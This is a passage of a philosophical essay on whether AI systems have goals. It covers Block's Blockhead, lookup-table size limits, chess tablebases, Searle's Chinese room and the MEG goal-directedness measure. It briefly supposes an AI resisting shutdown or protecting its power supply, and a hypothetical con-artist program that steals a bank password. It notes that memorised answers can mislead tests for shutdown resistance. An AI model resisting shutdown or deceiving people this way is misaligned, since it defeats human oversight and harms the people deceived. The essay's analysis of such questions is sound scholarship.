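Block used Blockhead to attack the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He had first strengthened this view by defining intelligence as a capacity, so that the view wouldn't exclude an intelligent person who is paralysed or plays dumb. Blockhead has this capacity, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster." If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it there. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

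Block compared Blockhead to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves into the other game. Jones plays brilliantly, but only because the grandmasters do. Block thought Blockhead was unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because its replies are second-hand. In a footnote, he said it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the same table without any programmers. He admitted that he couldn't say what richer processing would consist of. He also allowed that Martians might be intelligent even if their processing were quite different from ours, since ruling out one mechanism doesn't mean requiring the human one.

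*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, Blockhead doesn't separate behaviour from mechanism. But Block assumed that the programmers do their job properly, so any revealing reply a judge found would be a mistake in the table, which the programmers could correct.

### Whether Blockhead has goals

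Block hardly discussed goals. He remarked in another footnote, without arguing for it, that the machine has no mental states, which would mean it can't want anything.

The question is easier to see if the programmers imitate a con artist instead of an aunt, and store everything the con artist would say to get the judge's bank password. If the judge is suspicious, the machine prints a plausible excuse, and if the judge changes the subject, it prints replies that lead back to banking.

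Under a purely behavioural definition, Blockhead has the con artist's goal for that hour, since it has her policy. It also passes Dennett's comparative test, because someone who treats the machine as trying to get the password will predict its replies much better than someone who doesn't. Treating it this way seems right for the judge's purposes, because she could lose her savings to either the machine or the con artist.

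Blockhead has no goal under a typical internal definition, because it doesn't represent getting the judge's password as an outcome or compare plans for getting it. Suppose someone changes one entry in its tree, so that it prints an insult where a con artist would have paid a compliment. A real con artist who let an insult slip would apologise. Blockhead would answer the judge's anger with the reply stored for a judge who took offence at the compliment, because its policy covers everything the judge might type but not a fault in its own output.

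Definitions by simplicity can go either way, depending on what they measure. Orseau and colleagues compare descriptions of a system's behaviour. The con artist's aim and her knowledge of people presumably take far less space to describe than a list of all her replies, so their method would probably count Blockhead as an agent, as it does AlphaGo's policy network. But one can also measure the machine itself. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a table with m entries of b bits each a score of

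log₂ m / (m × b)

For a million entries of 100 bits, that is about 20 divided by 100 million, or 0.0000002, and the score falls as the table grows. Blockhead therefore scores almost zero however well it converses. This is a definition of intelligence, but a definition of goal-directedness could similarly require a system to pursue its goal with much less storage than a list of responses would take. Applying that definition would require knowing how much storage the system uses, so it wouldn't be purely behavioural.

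Dennett had proposed a similar condition when Block presented an earlier version of the paper in 1978. Sensible replies would indicate intelligence only if the system avoided an exponential explosion of search, meaning that the work doesn't multiply with each extra step of the conversation. Block answered that this condition is about internal processing and so already concedes his point. He added that human brains may only postpone the explosion, in which case a strict version of the condition might exclude us.

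### How large the table would be

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, strings of 100 words. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10³²⁰ strings. If each atom could store one string, there would be about enough atoms for all the strings of 20 words.

Most of these strings are gibberish, but leaving them out wouldn't shrink Blockhead's table nearly enough. Block quoted an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) calculated the size of the tree version. He limited the judge to 500 characters a turn, made up mostly of common words, and still found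 about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at each turn. For fifty exchanges, he estimated that the whole tree would have about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. Multiplying out his figures gives nearer 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.

Block's main reply to the objection that his machine is impossible was that it only has to be logically possible. The claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly is about a concept, so one conceivable exception refutes it. He also argued that the machine might be physically possible. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, a tape with all the conversations on it could fit in a space the size of a human head. And the programmers could save space by limiting the machine to Basic English, which has 850 words, and by having it imitate someone who gets bored and rambles, with a few tricks like ELIZA's.

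The savings are too small, because even a vocabulary of 850 words gives about 10²⁹³ strings of 100 words. McDermott also objected to the tricks. Nobody has made a realistic proposal for shrinking the tree much without taking on the hard problems of AI, such as how to represent knowledge and follow a topic, and a program that solved those problems would no longer be a simple table.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber addressed infinitely divisible matter in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He answered that current physics limits how much information a region can hold, however finely its matter divides. The limit depends on the region's surface area and is about 10¹²⁰ bits for the accessible universe.

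### What a conversation can reveal about the mechanism

Shieber granted that Blockhead is conceivable and that passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He asked what we could conclude about a machine that passes and is no larger than the universe.

He assumed a generous 10²⁰⁰ bits of storage. English carries about five bits of information per word, and each extra bit doubles the number of conversations a table must cover. A table of 10²⁰⁰ bits can therefore cover only about 670 bits of conversation, or around 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. It would lack most possible conversations longer than that. Even if physicists had underestimated the universe's capacity by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would rise only to about 800 words.

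The judge doesn't need to know which conversations are missing. Suppose a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, and the judge tries k of them chosen at random. The probability that it does well in more than three quarters of them is less than

e^(−k/16)

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Shieber compared this to an interactive proof, in which someone checks a claim by asking random questions and becomes almost certain that it is true without being able to deduce it. If the machine keeps passing, it almost certainly isn't reading its replies from a complete list.

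So we can infer something about a system's mechanism from its behaviour once we add a fact about physics. But the inference requires randomly sampled questions, and real judges ask what occurs to them, so a table of answers to popular questions might fool a lot of people. Showing that a system isn't a lookup table is also a fairly weak conclusion. A robot that gets round obstacles in more situations than it could store must work out some of its responses as it goes, but it may be following a few rules of thumb rather than comparing plans.

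In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque argued for a stronger conclusion using a conversational task much simpler than the Turing test. He held that even this simpler behaviour is so complex that nothing could produce it without the appropriate mental qualities. He was mainly answering John Searle's Chinese room, another thought experiment about conversation without understanding.

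Even a simple task can require a lookup table too large to build. A table of products for every pair of two-digit numbers has about 10,000 entries and could be printed. For pairs of 50-digit numbers it would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, although the method children learn at school takes only a few thousand small steps. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory a task needs grow as the task gets larger. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, recommends the subject to philosophers as a source of insight, without claiming that it dissolves their problems. For multiplication, the theory implies that a machine that always gets 50-digit products right must be using some method. It doesn't settle whether using a method amounts to understanding multiplication, and Levesque's conclusion seems to need a claim of that kind.

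### Turning a program into a table

McDermott defended Blockhead against the comparison with a toaster. He started by assuming that an ordinary program could imitate Aunt Bertha. The program reads the judge's remark, works out a reply from its stored information, updates that information and waits for the next remark. Since the judge can type only finitely many things, a programmer with unlimited space could write a separate branch for each possible remark and calculate the reply in advance. The programmer could do the same for each later remark until the branches covered the whole hour of conversation. The program would then be Blockhead, a gigantic list of instructions to print a particular reply if the judge has typed a particular thing.

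Software engineers often make small changes of this kind so that a program doesn't repeat work. None of these changes alters what the program does, and McDermott found no step at which the program would stop being intelligent. He concluded that if the original program had mental states, we can't simply deny them to the table.

McDermott thought the table had to come about in this way or by chance. If a team of actors had written the replies, the table would be a recording of their thoughts. An actor who typed Bertha's replies live from another room would obviously be cheating. It would still be cheating if a team of actors prepared replies to everything the judge might say in the next turn, or in the next two, and he saw no point at which preparing further ahead would stop being cheating.

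But gradual changes can add up to a real difference, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. By McDermott's own account, the program starts with a record that Bertha's husband is called Herb, which it uses whenever he comes up. By the end, that record has been replaced by a vast number of entries with "Herb" in them.

The con artist's goal would disappear in the same way. In the original program, one record might list the password as the target, and changing that record to her address would redirect the whole conversation. In the finished table, the goal isn't stored in any one place, so changing it would mean rewriting nearly every entry. An internal definition that requires a represented outcome would count the original program as goal-directed but not the table, with doubtful cases in between.

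### Whether an unbuildable example counts

Ngo advises using only buildable examples. The argument for this is that a definition of goal-directedness meant to help people spot dangerous AI systems only has to classify the systems that will exist. Misclassifying a machine larger than the universe would harm nobody. McDermott quotes a similar defence of Turing by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing wasn't defining thought, so his test needs to work only in the actual world.

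We also have some reason to distrust our intuitions about such a machine. People who compare Blockhead to a toaster are probably imagining a reel of tape and a simple reader rather than a tree with 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. McDermott suspected that many of them have seen an ordinary chatbot and vaguely suppose that a longer one would be enough.

One reason to use an extreme case like Blockhead is that it isolates one feature. A person is more flexible than a thermostat and also has much more going on inside, so if we say that only the person has goals, we can't tell which difference we are responding to. Blockhead matches a person's behaviour exactly and differs only in mechanism. Physicists learn from frictionless surfaces for much the same reason, though nobody has ever made one. If the con-artist table has no goal, then having a goal takes more than behaving in a certain way.

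Block's reply that logical possibility is enough works against a behavioural definition of what a goal is, and anyone who shares his intuition about the table should reject such a definition. The reply doesn't work against a researcher who only offers a behavioural test for real systems. Blockhead still shows that the test assumes a real system can't have stored all its responses in advance. That assumption is safe for long conversations but false for small tasks. In a toy world with ten situations, a list of ten actions can lead a robot to the exit by the same route a planning program would find.

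The ten-entry list also shows that we can separate behaviour from mechanism without an impossible machine. We can write both programs in an afternoon, run them, and see what happens when a wall moves. That lets us check our descriptions of them, which we can't do with Blockhead. This seems a better reason to follow Ngo's advice than Blockhead's size.

### Chess endgame tablebases

The ten-entry list is so small that its success isn't impressive. Chess players have a much larger one, the endgame tablebase, which records the outcome under best play for every position with only a few pieces left. The best-known set, Syzygy, has been complete for seven pieces, including the kings, since 2018. It stores about 424 trillion seven-piece positions in roughly 18 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard disks. Compression reduces the storage to about a third of a bit per position on average.

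Each extra piece multiplies both the number of positions and the storage by more than a hundred. The six-piece tables take about 150 gigabytes. Chess has around 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so nobody will store them all this way.

To fill such a table, a program works backwards from the end of the game. It first marks every position in which a player is in checkmate as lost for that player. It then marks a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. The program repeats these two steps until nothing changes, then marks the remaining positions as draws. A program that plays from the finished table never turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

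A behavioural definition based on reaching an outcome from many starting points counts the tablebase as having the goal of winning, because it wins from any position that can be won. The tablebase also does well on Dennett's test, since treating it as a player who wants to win lets you predict how the game will end. But you often can't predict its next move this way, because some of its moves baffle even grandmasters.

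The tablebase generalizes badly. If the players agree to count stalemate as a win for the side that delivers it, a person adjusts at once, and a search program needs only a small edit. The tablebase keeps playing by the old rules until somebody recalculates it.

How an internal definition applies to the tablebase depends on what the table stores. If it stored a move for each position, the machine would only look the move up. Actual tablebases store results, so the program that uses one tries each legal move, looks up the resulting position, and picks the best. This one-move search compares options by their outcomes but doesn't examine sequences of moves, so it would hardly satisfy Ngo's planning criterion. Storing results also makes the machine easier to redirect, because changing "pick the best" to "pick the worst" would make it play to lose. A machine that only looked up stored moves would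 have no such instruction to change.

Simplicity measures disagree again. The program that fills the table is short, so on Kosoy's measure the tablebase, like a chess champion, scores low for its play unless we also count time and memory. The formula in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* divides about 49 bits by about 150 trillion, so the result is practically zero.

Any planning took place while the table was being filled. The program that filled it compared every move in every position by where it led, before any game began, and never played a game itself. The system contains the comparison of outcomes that an internal definition requires if we count the program and the table together, as Flint counts the builders and the house, but not if we count the table alone.

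Similarly, a neural network's planning can happen during training. AlphaGo Zero learned its quick judgements about promising moves from the results of its own searches. Someone who inspected such a network might find few signs of planning, even though its moves came from a great deal of planning. But plans worked out in advance apply only to the situations somebody included. The tablebase has no entry for someone reaching for the plug, so it can't respond.

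### Whether language models are Blockheads

When language models began to hold long conversations, philosophers asked whether they were more or less Block's machine. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes Blockhead as retrieving its answers from an enormous memory without understanding or flexibly processing the questions, and some critics describe language models in similar terms. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls this criticism the memorization challenge. On this view, a model has stored the answers to a great many questions and uses shallow rules to extend them to new ones.

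No language model is literally a Blockhead. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 16 trillion bits. By Shieber's estimate, a table of that size could cover only about 44 bits of conversation, or nine words.

A model could still be a table with something added. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats this as a question about the model's algorithm, which its successes alone don't settle. It points out that a multiplication table ending at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. One can therefore test a model on cases it can't have stored, and also examine its internal computation.

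*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a network on modular addition and examined how it worked inside. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A clock with 100 hours has 10,000 possible sums, few enough to memorise. The network first memorised its training examples and later learned a general method. Further training then removed the parts that had done the memorising. So a network can be close to a lookup table at one stage of training and not at another, even if it answers the training examples correctly at both.

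The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reviewed behavioural evidence and studies of models' internal workings. It found that the evidence mostly supports the view that the models are more than approximate lookup tables, with some qualifications.

These papers are about reasoning and representation, and a model that works out its replies may still not compare plans or represent an outcome it is aiming at. Memorised answers can also mislead researchers who test for goals. Suppose they want to know whether a model would resist being switched off, and they use a scenario that people have discussed widely online. A well-behaved reply might come from something close to a stored answer, which would make it weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere. A varied set of new scenarios would be harder to answer from memory, for the same reason that Shieber's judge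 can detect a lookup table.

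## The Chinese room, a program carried out by hand

One reason to deny that Blockhead has goals is that it never works anything out, but an ordinary program calculates its replies. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined running such a program by hand.

Searle knows no Chinese. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, and people outside pass him a second batch and then a third. Rules in English tell him how to match symbols in one batch with symbols in another by shape alone, and which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he hands back answers.

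Searle based the Chinese room on a program by Roger Schank and colleagues that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. If a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, readers infer without being told that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could draw similar conclusions. Searle supposes that the rules in the room eventually become so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still has no idea that the story is about a hamburger.

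### What the argument targets

Searle was attacking a view he called strong AI, on which a computer with the right program literally understands things, simply because it runs that program. He had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind. He also didn't deny that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, quotes a short version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

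- Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shapes.
- Rules about shapes are not enough to give symbols a meaning.
- Minds have contents that mean something.
- Therefore no program is enough by itself to produce a mind.

The story of the room supports the claim about rules and shapes, and it makes Searle's conclusion broader than Block's. Block thought Blockhead's processing was too simple, so on his view a program with richer processing could still be intelligent. Searle held that a person could follow any program without understanding what the symbols are about. Requiring a system to plan instead of looking up its replies therefore doesn't answer his objection.

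The argument is about understanding, and more generally about what philosophers call intentionality, the feature that makes some mental states about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. Searle counts desires and intentions as intentional states too, so if he is right, running a program is never enough to produce a desire. This matters for goal-directedness only if having a goal requires a desire, or at least a representation that means something to the system that has it.

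Suppose the man in the room is running the con-artist program in Chinese. One sheet of paper lists the judge's bank password as the target, and the rules use that sheet to choose what to ask next. The man hands out charming replies until the judge gives the password away. He wasn't trying to get it, and might be horrified to learn what he had done, but the conversation kept returning to banking because the rules chose questions based on the target.

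### The systems reply

Many of Searle's critics said that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. One could similarly say that the whole system is trying to get the password.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the calculations in his head. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either. He added that the reply would count far too many things as understanding. A stomach processes information at some level of description, and nobody wants to say that it understands anything.

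In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett accused Searle of confusing levels. The critics were claiming that the whole system can have abilities its parts lack, not that paper gives the man new abilities. In the same way, a person can enjoy a pizza although no part of her does. Searle replied that he accepted the distinction between levels but it didn't help, because neither the man nor the whole system has any way to attach meanings to the symbols.

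His answer works less well for goals than for understanding. Once the man has memorised everything, we can still ask what would change the Chinese conversation. If he gets hungry, it stays the same as long as he keeps following the rules. If somebody tricks him into memorising "address" in place of "password", in symbols he can't read, the conversation turns to where the judge lives. So the replies are aimed at something unrelated to his own wishes, even though all the processing happens in his head. The stomach isn't much of a problem for goals either. Nagel accepted that the kidneys help keep the blood's water content steady as a goal, and he didn't think that kidneys understand anything.

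### The robot reply

Another reply was to put the computer inside a robot, with a camera to see through and limbs to move. Searle answered by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and doesn't intend to move the robot's arm. Searle concluded that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

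Searle granted that if a robot behaved like a person across a wide range of situations, we would be unable to resist supposing that it had mental states. But he thought we should give up that belief once we learned that a formal program accounts for everything the robot does.

A small version of this robot is easy to build. A clerk has 25 symbols, one of them circled, and a list of which symbols are neighbours. Following her rules, she writes 0 beside the circled symbol, 1 beside its neighbours, 2 beside their unnumbered neighbours, and so on. Whenever someone sends her a symbol, she sends back its lowest-numbered neighbour.

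She doesn't know that the symbols stand for squares in a maze and that the circled one is the exit. Each symbol she receives gives a robot's position, and her reply determines where it goes next. The robot takes a shortest route to the exit from any square. If somebody moves a wall, she gets a new list and renumbers the symbols, and the robot goes round the wall. The whole process takes a few minutes.

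The clerk has never heard of the exit, so she doesn't want the robot to reach it. But the robot's behaviour is easy to predict from that goal, and it recovers when someone moves it. The arrangement also meets many of the conditions in a typical internal definition. The circled symbol picks out an outcome, the numbers allow routes to be compared by length, and circling a different symbol would send the robot somewhere else. Searle would say that the symbol doesn't mean "exit" to the clerk, the robot or the two together.

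In his 1982 letter, Dennett stressed that a running program connected to the right equipment has real effects. It can control an oil refinery or guide a nuclear missile, not just simulate doing so. Searle replied that two systems can control the same behaviour even if only one has mental states, just as steam and electric locomotives can pull the same train. These claims are compatible. Searle's distinction doesn't affect what the missile will hit, which is the main thing someone worried about it needs to know.

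### Goals that people assign

Searle also explained why people talk as if simple machines had minds. We make tools to serve our own purposes and then describe the tools in terms of those purposes, as when we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. He assumed that thermostats have no beliefs, which Dennett didn't accept, and said that any theory implying they do is false.

An assigned goal is one that a system has only because of how people use or describe it. If a shopkeeper decides that her automatic door is for keeping out draughts instead of letting in customers, its assigned goal changes even though the door stays the same. A system's own goal doesn't depend in this way on what anybody thinks.

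The maze robot would still go to the exit if its builders decided that it was really meant to find the kitchen, so its goal isn't merely assigned. Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon is a more alarming case, because it hunts people its designer never meant to harm. In both cases, what the machine steers towards is a fact that isn't up to its makers or observers, but that fact doesn't show that the target means anything to the machine.

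Searle contrasts real mental states with convenient ways of talking about tools, which leaves little room for anything in between. His argument may show that running a program doesn't give a system goals that mean something to it, but not that every goal we find in a programmed machine comes from our description of it.

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett argued that the right program, running on a fast enough machine, has derived intentionality, and that no other kind exists. On that view, people also lack the intrinsic kind of goal that Searle says computers lack. Dennett also complained that Searle had no way to detect such goals in anyone but himself. For all an outsider could tell, the brains of left-handed people might only imitate the brains that have them.

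### How long one word would take

The room runs an ordinary program that reuses the same rules for every conversation, so it doesn't need an impossibly large table as Blockhead does. But a person would take far too long to run the program.

GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI that researchers have also used in experiments on goal-directedness, gives an idea of the scale. Language models handle text in word-pieces, which are short words or parts of longer ones. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this model has 20.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but only 3.61 billion are active for any one word-piece. Assume that each active parameter requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition:

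2 × 3.61 billion = 7.22 billion operations

At one operation a second, without breaks, each word-piece takes the man about 229 years. He also has to process the question. If the question and the answer have ten word-pieces each, he needs 19 rounds of calculation rather than 20, because he can stop once he has produced the last piece. That takes about 4,300 years.

The paperwork is much more manageable. The model's file is 12.8 gibibytes (about 13.7 billion bytes), which would fill about 18,000 books of 500 pages at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page. A million clerks sharing the arithmetic and passing results to each other instantly would need about two hours for each word-piece. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory can run the same program, so only the version carried out by a man is impractical. Searle's argument is about programs, whatever runs them, so it applies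 to buildable systems in a way that Blockhead doesn't.

The numbers give some reason to distrust the intuition, though, because few people who imagine the room picture a man multiplying numbers for thousands of years to answer one question. Dennett thought Searle's phrase "bits of paper" made the system sound too much like a man on his own, and suggested picturing the man together with the Library of Congress and its staff.

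Dennett also thought that speed itself mattered. He imagined two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. Only the fast one could guide a body through the world, so he thought we might reasonably say that it had a mind and the slow one didn't. He cited the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At one operation a second, a single second of that work would take about 32 million years.

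Speed matters for goals, although it doesn't answer Searle, because following the rules faster wouldn't teach the man any Chinese. A computer running the con artist's program could empty the judge's account within hours, while the man in the room would take 229 years to produce the first word-piece. A policy, as defined so far, ignores how long the system takes to choose an action, so by that standard the computer and the room behave identically. If waiting counts as an action, their policies are very different, and the room is very bad at stealing passwords. A behavioural definition for real systems should probably count waiting as an action.

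### Which definitions the room tests

A purely behavioural definition doesn't have to address the Chinese room argument if it claims only to classify systems by what they do. The definition depends only on the room's replies, which are the same whether or not anything in the room understands Chinese. A defender of the definition can accept the objection that the room doesn't really want the password and still say that its behaviour is aimed at getting it.

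Dennett can't dismiss the room so easily, because he held that a system really has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behavior well enough, and Searle denied this. In 1995, again in The New York Review of Books, Searle said that *Fast Thinking* assumes that whatever behaves as if it had mental states must have them. The Chinese room was meant to challenge that assumption, so Dennett needs independent support for it.

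The Chinese room poses a problem for internal definitions that require a system to represent its goal but don't explain what "represent" means. Okasha's proposal is one example. He allows the inner state to be unconscious, but that doesn't avoid the problem, since Searle insisted in 1995 that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese either consciously or unconsciously. Ngo's criterion of self-awareness, which requires a system to understand that it is part of the world, raises the same question about what "understand" means.

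One solution is to define representation by its function. The clerk's circled symbol represents the exit because it guides the choice between routes, and because circling another symbol would redirect the robot. Researchers can test such a claim by changing the symbol. But a thermostat's dial represents a temperature in much the same way, so the definition must also require something like comparing plans to exclude thermostats.

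Alternatively, a definition could require that the goal mean something to the system. If Searle is right, no computer would then have goals merely because of the program it runs, and the premise that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed would lose much of its support. The systems would be no safer, though, because a program that protected its power supply would protect it just as well without understanding what electricity is.

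## A mouse looking for cheese and a formal measure of its goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, Matt MacDermott, James Fox and colleagues defined maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a numerical version of Dennett's comparative test. A system's MEG score for a given goal is how much better we predict its actions by assuming that it pursues that goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The score doesn't depend on whether the goal means anything to the system, which is Searle's question.

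The example is a simulated mouse in the middle of a small grid. A block of cheese lies to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then either moves towards it and gets it or moves away and misses it. This takes a few minutes to program, and most of the counterexamples below are just as easy to build.

### From a causal model to a score

The calculation starts from a causal model, a description of which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. The cheese's position S affects the mouse's move D, because the mouse can see the cheese. S and D together determine the outcome T, which is whether the mouse gets the cheese.

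Next, we have to propose a decision, a target and a utility function. Suppose the decision is D, the target is T, and the utility is +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. This is only a hypothesis about the mouse, and the score will measure how well it predicts what the mouse does.

We then need to know how a mouse with that utility function would behave. Expecting perfection would be too strict, because a single wrong turn would refute the hypothesis. Instead, for every level of expected utility that the mouse could reach, MEG uses the most random policy that reaches it. (Entropy is the standard measure of randomness, hence the name.) The hypothesis then assumes nothing about the mouse except what it is after and how well it does. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

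q(a | s) = exp(β · E[U | a, s]) / Σ_b exp(β · E[U | b, s])

Here q(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, E[U | a, s] is the expected utility of that action, and the sum covers every available action b. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it favours the better actions more strongly. When β is negative, the policy favours the worse actions.

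The last step is to find which of these policies best predicts what the system actually does, and to subtract the accuracy of a random guess:

MEG_U(π) = max_q E_π[ Σ ( log q(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

π is the system's real policy, n is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all the decisions the system makes. E_π means that we average over the situations and actions that π produces.

Take a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The most random policy with that expected utility also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, so

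e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.8

which gives e^(2β) = 4, and β = log 2. The average log-probability that this policy gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess gives log ½, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19, which is the mouse's score.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable at infinite β, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. A mouse that always goes left is just as predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict what it does. It gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse does, so it scores 0.

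We can also read the score as evidence. At a score of 0.19 per move, 25 moves by the first mouse would typically favour the cheese hypothesis over pure chance by about 120 to 1.

If we don't know which utility function to propose, we can try a whole class of them and keep the highest score. The mouse example has effectively only three: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

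### Three properties

MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score doesn't change if we multiply the utility function by any nonzero number or add a constant to it. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. An older technique in effect fixes β at 1. If the cheese is worth 1 and its absence −1, it predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese with probability 0.88. If we write the same preference as 2 and −2, the prediction rises to 0.98, so a perfect mouse would look more goal-directed only because we used bigger numbers. MEG avoids this by fitting β to the behaviour.

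They also proved that the score is never below zero and never above the sum of log n over all decisions. A completely random policy scores zero, and a policy reaches the maximum if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. For one choice between two moves, the maximum is log 2, or 0.69. Since the maximum grows with the number of decisions, a mouse that makes 100 separate choices and gets 80 per cent of them right scores about 19, far above the 0.69 of a perfect mouse that chooses once. Comparing scores between tasks is therefore misleading unless we at least divide each by its maximum.

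The third property is that a system scores zero for any target its decisions can't affect. Several of the objections below depend on it.

### What happened in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The system starts in the top left corner and the goal square is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. Wind pushes the system one extra square up with probability 0.3.

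In one experiment, they mixed random actions into good play. The score for the true reward fell from 2.4 with 10 per cent random actions to 0.95 with 30 per cent, 0.20 with 50 per cent and 0.003 with 70 per cent. They also searched for the utility function over positions that best predicted the behaviour, using a small neural network to represent the candidates. Those scores were higher but also fell, from 26.1 at 10 per cent to 2.9 at 50 per cent and 0.10 at 70 per cent.

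In the other experiment the play was optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets easier, though it rises slightly at the end. Doing well at a task is weaker evidence that a system was aiming at it if many policies do well. The other column stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares every time, which makes it look like a system whose only goal is to reach those squares. In the first row, the search scored lower than the true reward, although its candidates should have included something close to that reward. The search can miss the best candidate, so its score is only a lower bound.

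Comparing the two experiments raises a doubt, which the paper doesn't discuss, about whether a low MEG score means weak goal-directedness. Flawless play with one goal square scored 37.8, but when one action in ten was random, the score for the true reward was only 2.4. A waiter who drops one glass in ten is still trying to carry the glasses. The likely cause of the low score is that MEG allows for only a particular kind of incompetence. Its best-fitting policy always earns the same expected reward as the real system, and makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward much less often than mistakes that lose little. A system that errs just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else loses a lot of reward, so the policy that matches its reward has to be very random in the safe squares, where it then predicts the system's actions badly.

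### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard give several counterexamples to this definition. In the first, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good. They argue that wandering at random is therefore indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that the definition counts any system as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

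But the formula gives the mouse a score of zero. The mouse's utility is −1 whatever it does, so every policy is equally successful, and the most random of them is to move at random. Assuming that the mouse wants cheese therefore predicts its behaviour no better than a random guess. Rajcic and Søgaard know that the score is zero, but reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score any behaviour can get here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But zero is also the lowest score MEG ever gives, so the definition doesn't count any of these behaviours as goal-directed.

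The example shows that the definition can be too narrow. Suppose the mouse is following the smell of cheese that somebody took away an hour ago. It is still looking for cheese, just as the hawk is looking for its dead master, but both score zero on the measure.

A small change to the example makes this result look arbitrary. Suppose the smell leads to real cheese one time in a million, and the mouse can't tell when. Following the smell is then very slightly better than ignoring it. Because the score doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, a mouse that follows the smell with probability 0.8 scores 0.19 again. If the smell never leads to cheese, the score drops to zero, although the mouse behaves the same way.

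We could fix this by using the probabilities the mouse acts on instead of the true ones. But then we would have to work out its beliefs as well as its goal, and, as we saw with Kosoy's measure, a strange enough belief can make almost any behaviour look sensible. A more practical fix is to score the mouse over many grids, some with cheese and some without.

The second counterexample replaces the mouse with a stone. A stone can't move, so Rajcic and Søgaard say its random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour. They allow that the third property may already deal with this case, and it does. If the stone has only one option, n is 1 and the score is log 1 − log 1 = 0. If we suppose it chooses between left and right but the choice has no effect, the score is still zero.

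The stone is a problem for MEG only if we give it options that it doesn't have. Suppose we say that it could roll left, roll right or stay, and that it always stays. If its goal is to be where it is, staying is the only best policy, so it scores the maximum, log 3. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem. To use MEG, somebody has to decide what the system could have done instead, and the formula can't show whether that decision is right.

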